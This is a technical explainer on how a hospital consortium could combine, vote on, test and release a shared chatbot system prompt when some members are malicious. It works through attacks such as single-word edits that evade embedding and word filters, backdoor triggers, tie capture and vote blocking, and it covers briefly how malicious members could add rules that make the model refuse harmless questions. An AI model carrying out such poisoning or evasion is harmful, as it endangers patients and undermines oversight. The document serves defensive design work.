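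| Format | Honest median | Honest 90th percentile | Attack median | Caught by encoder | Caught by word filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 | 38% | 81% |
| Fixed fields | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 | 50% | 75% |
| Short answer | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 | 50% | 50% |

With short answers, the median honest distance fell about twenty-fold, but the 90th percentile fell by just over a third. The attacks stayed about as far away as before. Fixed fields reduced the honest median by only about a quarter.

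Xu and colleagues emphasise that the typical attack moved outside the range of 90% of honest texts, but this did not make detection much easier. The encoder caught 8 of the 16 attacks (50%) instead of 6 (38%), and the word filter caught fewer than it had with free text. The attacks were also cruder than those in the main comparison, so all the detection rates are probably too high.

When answers are short, most honest texts are nearly identical, so a coordinator could count matching answers. This is close to choosing from a menu and has the same drawback for the rural hospital. Fixed fields are a better compromise for the hospitals. A form could ask for the symptom, the patients concerned, the action, the time limit and any exceptions. A clinician could then easily find an exception for chest pain in its own field, even if the form's distance from the others were small.

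### From rationales to prompts

The finding most likely to transfer to prompts is that an encoder can overlook a small but important change in a text on the expected topic. The exact figures probably won't transfer, because a rationale explains one verdict, while a prompt contains many rules and affects every later answer. Hospitals that edit a common page will also produce more similar texts than agents that write from scratch, but as the example with 20-word differences showed, this does not stop an attacker who changes only one word. Xu and colleagues did not test prompts or refusals, and their agents and attackers all used the same older model.

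The word filter might do worse on prompts than on rationales. Suppose the shared vocabulary is the 250 different words of the broadcast page. A malicious hospital adds the word "not", which already appears elsewhere on the page, so its score is 0. The rural hospital adds its rule about telephone consultations, which introduces 12 new words. Its score is 1 − 250/262, or about 0.05, so the filter ranks the rural hospital as more suspicious.

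All the agents in the experiment by Xu and colleagues saw the same evidence, so an honest agent had little reason to mention something the others did not. But hospitals have different patients, and Brito and Baquero (2026) point out in *When Latent Agents Lie* that an honest participant can be an outlier because it saw information the others did not. They studied teams of language models in which each member held part of the evidence and passed its internal state to a coordinator. When they removed a member with essential evidence, 10 of 21 previously correct answers changed. A checker that read the members' visible statements often rejected useful honest evidence.

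If the hospitals use a distance filter, they should therefore use it to order the pages for a clinician to read rather than to discard any. They would also have to read the pages with low scores, because a page in which an attacker has changed one word will be among them.

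## Scoring candidates and voting on clauses

A distance filter measures only how the pages differ. To judge how well each page works, each hospital could instead run every candidate on its own past questions and send the coordinator a score from 0 to 1, such as the share of answers its clinicians would accept. Nobody has to merge the candidates' text, because the coordinator combines only the scores. These lie on a single scale, so it can take each page's median score just as it would take the median of one coordinate of a vector.

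### The median score

Suppose a page needs a score of 0.76 to be adopted. Five honest hospitals give it 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.75, and two malicious hospitals that want it adopted give it 1. The mean is about 0.78, so the page would pass even though every honest hospital scored it below 0.76. The median is 0.71, so the page would fail. If the malicious hospitals instead submitted 0 to block the page, the mean would fall to 0.49 but the median only to 0.66.

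The median score stays within the range of honest scores if fewer than half the hospitals are malicious (f < n/2), just as it does for each coordinate of a vector. There are too few malicious hospitals to supply both the middle score and every score on one side of it. If the honest hospitals all score a page above the bar, or all score it below, the malicious ones therefore cannot change whether it passes.

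Between these extremes, the attackers can sometimes decide the result. With seven hospitals, the median reaches the bar only if at least four scores do. Two malicious hospitals control two scores, so their votes are decisive whenever two or three of the five honest scores reach the bar. In the example, three honest scores reach a bar of 0.70, so the page would pass if the malicious hospitals submitted 1 and fail if they submitted 0.

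The median also gives honest hospitals little reason to exaggerate. *On Voting and Facility Location* (2015) notes that choosing the median report on a single scale is truthful, meaning nobody can bring the result closer to their preferred value by misreporting it. A hospital whose score is already above the median gains nothing by raising it to 1. This guarantee can fail if the hospitals score several qualities at once and combine the scores with the geometric median. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) proves that a participant can then gain by misreporting, though it describes strong incentives to do so as unlikely in practice.

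### Choosing between pages

The guarantee holds for a fixed bar but not for a contest between pages. Suppose the coordinator adopts whichever page has the higher median. The honest scores below list the hospitals in the same order for both pages.

| Page | Honest scores | Malicious scores | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.71, 0.75 | 0, 0 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.67, 0.69 | 1, 1 | 0.67 |

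Page B wins, although every honest hospital prefers page A. The coordinator can avoid this by subtracting each hospital's score for B from its score for A and taking the median of the differences. The honest differences range from 0.04 to 0.10, so the median stays positive whatever the two malicious values are, and A wins.

### Two tests with malicious scorers

Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, tested a similar idea on answers instead of prompts. In Jo's system, DecentLLMs, some language-model agents answer a question and others rate each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system takes the geometric median of each answer's ratings and picks the answer with the best result. It chose correctly on 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. Two voting schemes that accept a leader's answer once enough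 agents support it got 64 and 50, but Jo assumed which answer the leader would propose instead of running those schemes in full.

The test with malicious scorers used only one question. It had eight honest scorers and up to seven malicious ones, which gave full marks to a malicious answer and zero to all the others. DecentLLMs chose a correct answer when there were six malicious scorers but chose the malicious answer when there were seven, although honest scorers were still in the majority.

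The geometric median gets much weaker as the malicious share approaches half. The factor in its guarantee was 3.3 for two malicious hospitals out of seven, but it is 8 for six malicious scorers out of 14 and 16 for seven out of 15. An ordinary median of the total scores would have resisted the attack in this case. The honest scorers gave the malicious answer at most 39 points out of 100 and two of the correct answers at least 66 each, so with seven malicious scorers the medians would have stayed within those limits. The ordinary median is therefore safer if the hospitals only need one overall score for each page.

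Honest scorers can also be unreliable. In Jo's example, their scores for one wrong answer ranged from 17 to 94, and another wrong answer ranked above two correct ones. The malicious answers were easy to mark down because they contained advertisements and altered numbers. A page of instructions with a single bad exception would be harder to recognise as malicious.

The median helps with faulty scorers as well as malicious ones. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) simulated a network that pays language models according to scores from five small evaluator models. One evaluator tended to give better answers lower scores. Without any attack, the mean score correlated at 0.58 with a measure of how well the answers matched reference answers, while the median correlated at 0.75.

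Their detailed figures under attack are for a setting where 80% of evaluators were malicious. When the malicious evaluators lowered their scores, the average payment fell by 52% with the mean and 57% with the median. When they raised their scores, it rose by 39% with the mean and 45% with the median. The median did worse because it follows the majority, which was malicious here.

Tian and colleagues also tried giving more weight to evaluators that had agreed with the combined score in the past. Under these attacks, this weighting worked no better than the plain mean. One problem they identify is that each evaluator's own scores help determine the combined score it is judged against. Such weights would also gradually remove the rural hospital's influence in a consortium.

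The simulation used three evaluators at a time, which saves money but can let malicious evaluators exceed the fault budget. If two of the seven hospitals were malicious and the coordinator drew three at random to score a page, both would be drawn with probability 1/7 and would control the median. All seven hospitals should therefore score every page.

### The cost of testing every page everywhere

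If seven hospitals each propose a page, scoring them all takes 49 evaluations. *FedPOB* reduces this cost by letting participants learn from scores for prompts they have not tried. Each participant represents a prompt by its embedding u and predicts its score as θ·u. To estimate θ, participants upload two running totals,

W = sum of uuᵀ and b = sum of (score × u),

and a server adds up everyone's totals. Each participant then computes θ = (λI + W)⁻¹b, where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. It uses θ to choose its next prompt, favouring those with a high predicted score or a very uncertain one.

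On 22 tasks, the average accuracy of the best prompt rose from 66.3% with one participant to 70.1% with three and 71.2% with ten. None of the main experiments included a malicious participant. Because the server adds the totals, this method has the same weakness as a plain average. With only one prompt, u = 1 and a negligible λ, the prediction is the total score divided by the number of trials. If honest hospitals have run 20 trials with a total score of 8, the prediction is 0.4. A malicious hospital that reports one trial with a total of 13 raises it to 21/21, or 1. The server could reject a total that is impossible for one trial, but the hospital could instead invent more trials.

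The damage is limited because participants choose from their own lists of prompts. False scores can lead an honest hospital to a bad candidate but cannot add a new text to its list. The hospital also tests the prompt before adopting it. However, the predicted scores are based on embeddings, so if adding "not" to a rule barely moves the embedding, the predicted score usually barely changes either. The hospitals therefore still have to test the exact text.

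### Harm outside the scorers' cases

Suppose a malicious page mishandles fever in very young babies, and only the hospital with the children's ward has past questions about such cases. That hospital scores the page 0.3. The other four honest hospitals score it 0.9, and the two malicious ones score it 1. The median is 0.9, so the coordinator in effect discards the only score based on relevant evidence.

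Hospitals therefore need a way to report specific failures as well as give scores. Any hospital could submit a question that the page handles badly, with the patient's details removed. The others could run the question themselves, and a confirmed failure would block the page whatever its median score. A malicious hospital could not use this to block a good page unless the right answer was disputed, in which case clinicians would have to settle it. If the page contains a backdoor and no hospital's questions contain the trigger, every honest score may still be high and nobody will have a failure to report.

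### Approving one clause at a time

Scoring whole pages makes the hospitals accept or reject perhaps 40 rules together. They could instead vote on each clause and build the prompt from those that pass. If a clause receives a approvals, at most f come from malicious hospitals, so at least a − f are honest. This gives two useful thresholds:

- With f + 1 approvals, at least one honest hospital approves the clause.
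- A majority of the n − f honest hospitals certainly approve if a − f is more than (n − f)/2, which means that a must be more than (n + f)/2.

For seven hospitals with f = 2, these thresholds are three and five approvals.

The hospitals have to set a threshold for the number of approvals, not the share of votes cast. *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (Finanser and Talmon, 2025) studies groups that propose paragraphs and approve or reject one another's. In one simulation with 20 language-model agents, a paragraph needed approval from 70% of those who voted on it. One paragraph passed with 12 approvals and five rejections, and another with three approvals and no rejections. With a fault budget of f = 3, all three supporters of the second paragraph could have been malicious. The paper also describes rules that require a minimum level of approval, which would prevent this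 if the minimum were above f.

### How attackers block a needed rule

A high threshold keeps bad clauses out but makes good ones easier to block. The table shows how many of the five honest hospitals must approve a clause for each outcome when two others are malicious.

| Approvals required | Always passes | Attackers decide | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 |
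| 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 0 to 2 |
| 6 | never | 4 or 5 | 0 to 3 |

Raising the threshold shifts the range of honest approval counts in which the attackers decide the outcome, but doesn't shrink it. Suppose the hospitals require five approvals and vote on an urgent warning about a contaminated medicine. Four honest hospitals approve it, and the fifth rejects it because it finds the wording too alarming. The two malicious hospitals can then defeat the warning by rejecting it for the same stated reason.

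With n hospitals, f of them attackers, the approval threshold must be above (n + f)/2 but no higher than n − f. The lower bound guarantees that a majority of honest hospitals supports every adopted clause, and the upper bound guarantees that attackers cannot block a clause all honest hospitals want. Such a threshold exists only if n is more than 3f. With f = 2, seven hospitals can meet both conditions by requiring five approvals. Six hospitals would also need five approvals but have only four honest members.

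The hospitals could require five approvals to weaken a protection but only three to add one. The lower threshold would make it easier to add an urgent warning, but two attackers would then need only one honest hospital's approval to add a rule that makes the model refuse harmless questions.

These calculations treat honest votes as fixed, but honest hospitals also make mistakes. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, assume in a simulation that honest voters judge correctly whether a provision is harmful 85% of the time. Applying that figure to the five honest hospitals, with independent errors and two attackers who always vote the wrong way, gives these chances:

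| Approvals required | A harmful clause passes | A good clause passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 97% |
| 4 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 3% | 44% |

Even with five approvals required, an attacker who could keep proposing new versions of a harmful clause would have about an even chance of getting one approved within 26 votes. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because if all the hospitals lack the same kind of case, they will probably make the same mistake.

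In the simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, 1,000 citizens proposed provisions for a model's written constitution, and a committee of 50 voted on them. Model developers, all assumed to be honest, held half the seats, and randomly chosen citizens held the rest. The process counted as robust if, in at least 95% of runs, no more than a tenth of the adopted provisions were harmful. It met this standard with up to 55% of citizens malicious and proposing harmful provisions. At that level, malicious citizens would hold about 14 of the 50 seats, or 28%, so the committee would still have an honest majority. The result depends heavily on the developers' trusted seats, which a consortium of equal members may not have.

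Attackers could also block provisions without winning any votes. In another version of the attack, malicious citizens contested existing provisions whether or not there was real disagreement. The committee could consider only 20 items per round. Averaged over all malicious shares tested, 2,737 items were still waiting at the end, compared with 444 when attackers proposed harmful provisions instead. The share of harmless proposals that the committee adopted fell from 67% to 40%. Even without malicious citizens, 465 items were still waiting, so the hospitals would need enough reviewers as well as a limit on how many items each member may submit.

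Rules for ending the debate can create another way to block clauses. Finanser and Talmon prove that no rule can always maximise members' satisfaction and also guarantee that the document eventually settles. They therefore propose rules that become stricter over time. One of them multiplies a paragraph's approval share x by

e^(−αt(1 − x)),

where t is the number of proposals and votes so far and α sets how quickly the rule tightens. With α = 0.1 and a bar of 0.5, a clause that six of seven hospitals approve would drop out after 38 proposals and votes. A malicious hospital could be the one that objects and also generate most of that activity. Finanser and Talmon warn about a similar problem with rules that freeze the document after a fixed number of events, since one member could use them all up. A closing date would be safer for the hospitals.

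Some well-meant clauses fail because they help only a few members' patients. Beltoft and colleagues suggest recording a minority version beside the main one if the disagreement persists after discussion, comes from an identifiable group and concerns values rather than facts. The rural hospital might keep its telephone rule this way, as an option for its own patients.

### Clauses that are safe only separately

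Two sensible clauses can be dangerous together. For example, one clause might bar the model from sending patients back to a doctor about a problem that a doctor has assessed that week, and another might count a telephone consultation as an assessment. A patient whose chest pain returns after a reassuring phone call may then get no referral. An attacker could wait for the first clause to pass before proposing the second, and honest hospitals that read the second on its own might well approve it.

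Voting on each clause separately can also produce a policy that most hospitals reject, even when everyone is honest. Suppose all seven hospitals agree that the model should give children's doses only if it reliably asks for the child's weight and the shared dose table is up to date. They vote on each condition separately.

| Hospitals | Asks for weight reliably? | Table up to date? | Should it give doses? |
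|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| Result of the vote | yes, 5 to 2 | yes, 5 to 2 | no, 4 to 3 |

Both conditions pass with five approvals, so the model would give doses, although four of the seven hospitals think it should not. Researchers in judgement aggregation, which studies how groups combine yes-or-no judgements, call this the discursive dilemma. The problem gets worse with more clauses. If four clauses each pass by five votes to two, the eight rejections can be spread across all seven hospitals, so that none supports the complete set.

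Finanser and Talmon leave to future work rules that consider several paragraphs at once. The hospitals could check pairs of clauses for conflicts, but 40 clauses make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. They should at least score the assembled page and hold a final vote on it, keeping the current prompt if the vote fails. This loses some of the flexibility of voting on clauses and gives attackers another chance to block the result.

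### Voting on single words

The hospitals could split a prompt further, into its separate words. In *FedOne* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), participants share a table that gives the probability of choosing each word or word fragment at each position in the prompt. They adjust the table according to how well prompts drawn from it perform. On seven language tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the tuned prompts scored an average of 64.3, compared with 59.6 without a prompt.

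A coordinator could take the median of each probability, but FedOne uses only one randomly chosen participant per round. This reduced the number of queries to the language model to 2,000, from 20,000 with ten participants over the same number of rounds. It also leaves the coordinator with nothing to compare, because the participant's table replaces the shared one. If two of seven hospitals are malicious, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them is chosen during ten rounds, and a 29% chance that one is chosen in the last round. The main experiments did not include malicious participants.

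Using all seven hospitals in every round would allow a median, but the guarantee would apply to each word separately. In the earlier example of three medically sound rules about aspirin and paracetamol, "give", "children" and "aspirin" each have majority support in their own position, so a word-by-word median would produce the same dangerous sentence as the median based on edit distance.

### Who writes the candidates

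Scoring and voting can only select from the candidate prompts. If every candidate weakens the rule on chest pain, the one with the highest median score still weakens it. The current prompt should therefore always be a candidate, and each hospital should have the right to propose an alternative.

The order of the votes can matter as well. Suppose five honest hospitals compare three pages. Two rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by three to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. If the coordinator starts with A against B and puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C and puts the winner against A, A wins. The hospitals should fix the order, or a way to break such cycles, before they see the pages.

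Open proposals can also give members more to judge than they have time for. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes an earlier project in which about 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which led to a 75-clause constitution for a language model. Each statement received only 34 votes on average, so a few dozen coordinated accounts could have swung the vote on many of them. Seven hospitals can require everyone to vote on every clause if they keep the list short enough for their clinicians to read.

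## Keeping prompts separate and voting on answers

Clause votes still produce one shared prompt, and any harmful instruction that gets through can affect every patient. The hospitals could instead keep their seven prompts separate. When a patient asks a question, the coordinator runs the model seven times, once under each hospital's prompt. Each time, the model picks one answer from a fixed list, such as refusing, answering with a warning or referring the patient to a doctor, and the coordinator returns the answer with the most votes. A larger consortium could divide its members into groups that share no members, have each group tune a prompt jointly, and give each group one vote.

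### Why a margin above f is enough

Let V(a) be the number of votes for answer a, of which h(a) come from honest hospitals and b(a) from malicious ones. If y is the leading answer and z is any other, then

h(y) − h(z) = V(y) − V(z) − b(y) + b(z) ≥ V(y) − V(z) − f,

because b(y) is at most f and b(z) is at least 0. If y beats every other answer by more than f votes, the right-hand side is positive, so y is also the honest hospitals' leading answer. Xu and colleagues, who ran the experiment on climate claims, prove this result and show that no smaller margin is enough.

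With seven hospitals and f = 2, a 5–2 vote has a margin of 3. Even if both malicious hospitals voted with the majority, the honest hospitals still preferred the same answer by 3–2. A 4–3 vote has a margin of 1. If both malicious hospitals voted with the four, the honest hospitals preferred the other answer by 3–2. The coordinator can't tell whether this happened, so it should treat the vote as undecided. With three possible answers, the winner still needs five votes, because in a 4–2–1 vote the honest hospitals could be tied 2–2–1.

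The margin the hospitals need depends on whose votes they count. Suppose all seven are honest during a trial and vote 5–2. If two of the five later turn malicious and switch sides, the result becomes 3–4. Each switch cuts the margin by two because it takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up. If f hospitals could turn malicious, a margin measured in a trial therefore has to exceed 2f.

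| Votes counted | Margin needed | Example with f = 2 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes, including malicious ones | More than f | 5–2 | The winner is the honest hospitals' leading answer |
| Honest votes only | More than f | 4–1 | The honest hospitals' leading answer wins whatever the others do |
| All votes in a trial without attackers | More than 2f | 6–1 | The winner stays the same if any f hospitals turn malicious |

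### A poisoned prompt gets one vote

The proof does not depend on what the prompts contain. One hospital could use a written prompt while others use soft prompts or steering vectors. Voting on answers does not require measuring distances between prompts or averaging them, so it avoids the difficulties of merging text.

The proof also covers backdoors, which robust averages do not reliably stop. If a question contains the attacker's trigger, two poisoned prompts produce two harmful votes, while the five honest prompts work as usual. The hospitals don't need to know the trigger or suspect that one exists.

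However, the guarantee only ensures that the result follows the honest votes, which can be wrong. In the study by Zhai and colleagues, the trigger alone fooled the unchanged model about half the time. If all seven runs use the same model, such a trigger could corrupt the honest votes too. Running the prompts on different models would reduce this risk.

### How isolation can fail

The proof assumes that a malicious hospital affects only its own run, which is false if the model reads all seven prompts together or if each run sees the others' answers before it votes. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) cites a study by Wolf and colleagues in which models built on one another's answers, and a single deceptive participant was enough to cancel the gains from working together.

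If all seven hospitals start tuning from a broadcast prompt that an attacker has already poisoned, the same harmful instruction may survive in every version. In a long conversation, a reply written under a malicious prompt could also enter the conversation history and reach all seven runs when the patient asks the next question. The hospitals should therefore start from a prompt that clinicians have checked and keep unvetted replies out of the history.

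If groups overlap, one malicious hospital can spoil several prompts. Suppose the seven hospitals formed all 21 possible pairs and tuned one prompt per pair. Each hospital would belong to six pairs, and two malicious hospitals would spoil 11 of the 21 prompts, a majority. With disjoint groups, f malicious hospitals can spoil at most f votes, but seven hospitals in three groups have only three votes, so two malicious hospitals in different groups would control the result.

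### Certified ensembles

According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), the most popular way to get provable protection against poisoning is to train many models on separate data and let them vote. Cao, Jia and Gong applied this method to federated learning in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021). They trained each model on a random subset of participants and returned the label that most models chose. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the system provably labels correctly whatever a given number of malicious participants do.

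If m of n participants are malicious and each model uses k participants, the share of models with no malicious participant is

C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k participants from n. The remaining models might all switch from the leading label to the runner-up, so the leader's margin, as a share of all models, must be more than twice the spoiled share.

One of their tests is close to the size of a real consortium. It had 30 people, whose phones recorded their movements, and one model for each of the 435 possible pairs. Nine malicious people would spoil the models of 225 pairs, just over half, so certified accuracy fell to zero at nine. With a single averaged model, one malicious participant was enough to reduce certified accuracy to zero. The single model was more accurate when nobody attacked, because it learned from everyone's data.

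*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version with disjoint groups, which assigns participants by their registered identities so that an attacker can't choose which groups to join. With more groups, the system withstood more malicious participants but was less accurate when not under attack, because each model learned from fewer participants.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, applied the same idea to text that a model reads. Their method, RobustRAG, protects systems that search for relevant passages before answering. It has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers. A hospital's prompt is like one of these passages, because an attacker may have written either.

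| Study | Task | Malicious share | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao, Jia and Gong | Handwritten digits | 20 of 1,000 participants | 88% |
| *FLCert* | Handwritten digits | 100 of 1,000 participants | 81% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | 1 of 10 passages | 69% to 71% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Short written answers | 1 of 10 passages | 26% to 38% |

Without an attack, the two models tested answered 78% and 81% of multiple-choice questions correctly, so the guarantee covered most of their correct answers. Both were small models from 2023, and newer ones would probably score higher. None of these studies certified a refusal prompt, so the percentages do not predict how a hospital's rules would perform.

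*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) is somewhat encouraging for small consortia. By analysing how the individual models react to bad labels, it sometimes obtained stronger guarantees from ten models than the usual vote count gave with 1,000. But it assumes that the attacker can only change labels in the training data. A malicious hospital can submit any prompt it likes, so a consortium must still rely on the usual vote count to guard against one.

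### When the answers are free text

Two runs may give the same advice in different words, and a simple vote would count them as different answers. Xiang and colleagues tried two methods to address this. The first extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It then asks the model to write a reply from the keywords that reach a threshold alone. One malicious answer can raise any keyword's count by only one, so it can add only keywords that were one short of the threshold. To certify a result, the method tries every combination of these borderline keywords and checks the reply each time.

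This discards too much of a medical rule. The words "aspirin", "adults" and "children" might all pass the threshold without the information about which patients should be given aspirin.

The second method builds the reply one token at a time. It adds up each possible next token's probabilities across the separate runs and picks the token with the highest total if its lead is large enough. Otherwise it uses the token that the model would choose without any passages. In a consortium, that fallback would be the model without any of the hospitals' instructions, which the hospitals are unlikely to want when their prompts disagree about safety. On short biographies, the certified quality scores were about 39 to 51 out of 100, compared with 72 and 78 for the undefended models when nobody attacked. Some of the certified scores are estimates from a sample of the possible replies.

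Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain why certificates for single tokens cannot simply be combined into one for a sentence. The vote on the tenth token depends on the first nine being fixed. If an attacker can change the third, every later vote follows different text.

They also distinguish *stability*, which means that no token changes, from *validity*, which means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to achieve. Suppose that in a trial five hospitals' prompts refuse a request, two refer the patient to a doctor and none answers. Two malicious hospitals could change the result from "refuse" to "refer", so the result is not stable for f = 2. They could not make the harmful "answer" win, because that would take three switched votes, for a count of 2–2–3.

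Ghitu and Wicker trained models on separate parts of a dataset and certified which software tools an agent would call when an attacker had altered up to 0.5% of the data. For models trained on human preferences, they certified stability for eight tokens, far too few for a reply to a patient. Their limit is on the number of altered training examples, but a malicious hospital can alter all of its own. A consortium would therefore have to give each hospital its own part of the data, which leaves only seven votes. Ghitu and Wicker describe the time needed to run all the models as an open problem.

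Other recent certificates for systems that retrieve text depend on more than a count of votes:

- Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, look for the largest set of documents whose separate answers do not contradict one another. Their main theorem allows at most a fifth of the documents to be malicious and requires a contradiction detector with low error rates. It also applies only when the number of documents is large enough, and seven may not be.
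- Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, filter out documents that have an unusual effect on a model's internal state. Their proof assumes that every poisoned document is clearly separated from every honest one, and they acknowledge that this won't hold for every false document.
- *PRA-RAG* (2026) limits how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined material. As with soft prompts, a small shift might still reverse an answer.

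The first two methods finish by giving the surviving documents to the model together. If the hospitals did this with prompts, the prompts would no longer be isolated, and one malicious prompt that passed the filter could affect the whole reply. The scoring system that Jo tested has a similar weakness. Its agents write their answers separately, but each scorer then reads all the answers in a single input, so a malicious answer could influence the scores of the others.

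### Capturing a tie

Xu and colleagues found that their own voting system had a flaw that attackers could exploit without any clever text. Each of the ten agents, two of them malicious, could vote "support", "refute" or "insufficient". On one claim, five honest agents voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". Outvoting the honest majority would have taken three malicious agents, but the two votes for "support" were enough to tie the vote at 5–5. The system's published rule for breaking ties put "support" first, so the honest minority's answer won.

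The system's main route to a decision had never checked the margin. Xu and colleagues used 50 claims to test the effect of requiring one. The table shows how often the system reached a decision.

| Required margin | Attacks fixed in advance | Attackers see honest answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 90% | 92% |
| 1 | 88% | 92% |
| 2 | 86% | 84% |
| 3 (above f) | 72% | 64% |

Requiring a margin of 1 stopped this attack with almost no drawback, and no decision in either column then went against the honest agents' leading answer. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend it. But finding no errors in a sample of 50 claims is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%, and the proof does not cover a margin of 1 when f = 2. It requires a margin of 3, which left 14 of the 50 claims undecided with fixed attacks and 18 when the attackers saw the honest answers first.

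For a safety decision, the hospitals should probably accept leaving some questions undecided, since they can send those to a clinician. They should never use a tie-break rule to settle on a permissive answer.

### What separate prompts cost

Each question needs seven model runs. RobustRAG took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system, partly because each run read one passage instead of ten. The hospitals would not save time this way, because every run has to read a complete prompt. They could do all seven runs at once to keep the delay short, but would still pay for each one.

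The larger drawback is that the hospitals stop learning from one another. Suppose only the hospital with the children's ward knows that a certain dose is dangerous for babies. A merged prompt could spread that hospital's rule to all the others. In a vote, as with median scores, the other hospitals override it. The dangerous answer wins 6–1 and is certified with a margin of 5.

RobustRAG lets a run abstain when its passage contains nothing relevant, and the hospitals could do the same. The other six might then abstain, leaving the children's hospital with the only vote. But a margin above 2 requires at least three votes, so knowledge that only one or two hospitals have can never be certified. This follows from the threat model, since with f = 2 the only two hospitals voting might both be malicious.

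### Yes-or-no safety decisions

Voting suits a narrow question that every hospital's prompt can be used to answer, such as whether the model may reply to a request at all. Five "yes" votes would allow a reply, five "no" votes would block it, and a closer vote would go to a clinician. If all five honest prompts produce "no" votes on a dangerous request, two malicious ones cannot change the result, even if they contain a backdoor.

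As with clause votes, two attackers can block a decision by siding with one honest dissenter. Each blocked question goes to a clinician, so the attackers could overload the clinicians if the hospitals often disagree. Refusing all undecided requests would avoid this workload but would let the attackers deny patients useful answers.

The hospitals also need a safe way to write the reply after a "yes" vote. If the coordinator picked one of the five winning prompts at random, there could be a 40% chance that a malicious hospital had written it. It would be safer to use the seven prompts only for the vote and, if the result is "yes", to use a fixed prompt or a standard reply that clinicians have approved.

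## Testing, releasing and withdrawing a shared prompt

A malicious rule may survive any method of combining, choosing or voting on contributions. The hospitals therefore need further checks before they use the shared prompt with patients, and a way to withdraw it afterwards. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Failure it can catch or limit |
|---|---|
| 1. Test random questions | Common mistakes |
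| 2. Test questions that each hospital chooses | Harm to particular groups of patients |
| 3. Test sealed questions | A prompt adjusted to pass the known tests |
| 4. Rebuild the artefact without each hospital | Harm that depends on one hospital's contribution |
| 5. Read every change | A bad rule that no test question reaches |
| 6. Approve and sign the exact text | A change that the hospitals never approved |
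| 7. Release in stages and monitor | Failures that appear only in real use |
| 8. Roll back | Harm that would otherwise continue |

### How many random tests are enough

Suppose the prompt causes a harmful answer to a share p of patients' questions. If the hospitals draw N past questions at random, the chance that none of them reveals the failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so

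N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. A failure that affects one question in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests to find. If a clinician needs a minute to judge each answer, that is 50 hours of work. If the clinicians notice only 80% of harmful answers, the number of tests rises to 3,750.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the hospitals can, by the same arithmetic, be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A service that answers 10,000 questions a week could still give up to about ten harmful answers each week.

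This kind of sampling is unlikely to find a secret trigger, because p is the failure rate on the test questions and the attacker picks a trigger that those questions almost never contain. If the trigger combines two unrelated features that each appear in one question in 1,000, p is one in a million and the hospitals need about three million tests. If no past question contains the trigger, p is zero and sampling will never find it. Once the prompt is in use, the attacker may be able to make the trigger much more common.

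### Chosen questions and sealed questions

The hospitals can find some rare failures faster by targeting their tests. Suppose 2% of questions concern children, and the prompt mishandles one in 20 of those. The overall failure rate is then one in 1,000, so random testing needs about 3,000 questions, but about 60 questions on children would be enough. The hospital with the children's ward is best placed to write those questions. Every hospital should also test the rules that no contribution may weaken, varying the patient's age, history and wording. As with candidate pages, a confirmed failure should block release.

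Each hospital should also keep a set of test questions secret until all submissions are final, to stop attackers from tailoring their contributions to the tests. Two malicious hospitals would know their own questions but not those of the other five.

Sealed questions lose their value if attackers can keep submitting prompts. If a harmful prompt has a 5% chance of passing a fresh set of questions, the chance that it passes at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The hospitals should limit resubmissions and replace questions whose results have become known.

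Even careful testing can miss an honest mistake, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows. In April 2026, the company added a line to its coding tool's prompt to make answers shorter, after several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. While investigating user complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed that the new line lowered performance by 3%, and the company withdrew it four days after its release.

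Detecting a drop this small requires a large test. The hospitals would need roughly 2,900 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an accuracy of 80% from one of 77% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if they tested both versions on the same questions.

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

The hospitals can apply the same idea to contributors. The coordinator builds one prompt from all seven submissions and seven more that each leave out one hospital's submission, then runs the same tests on all eight.

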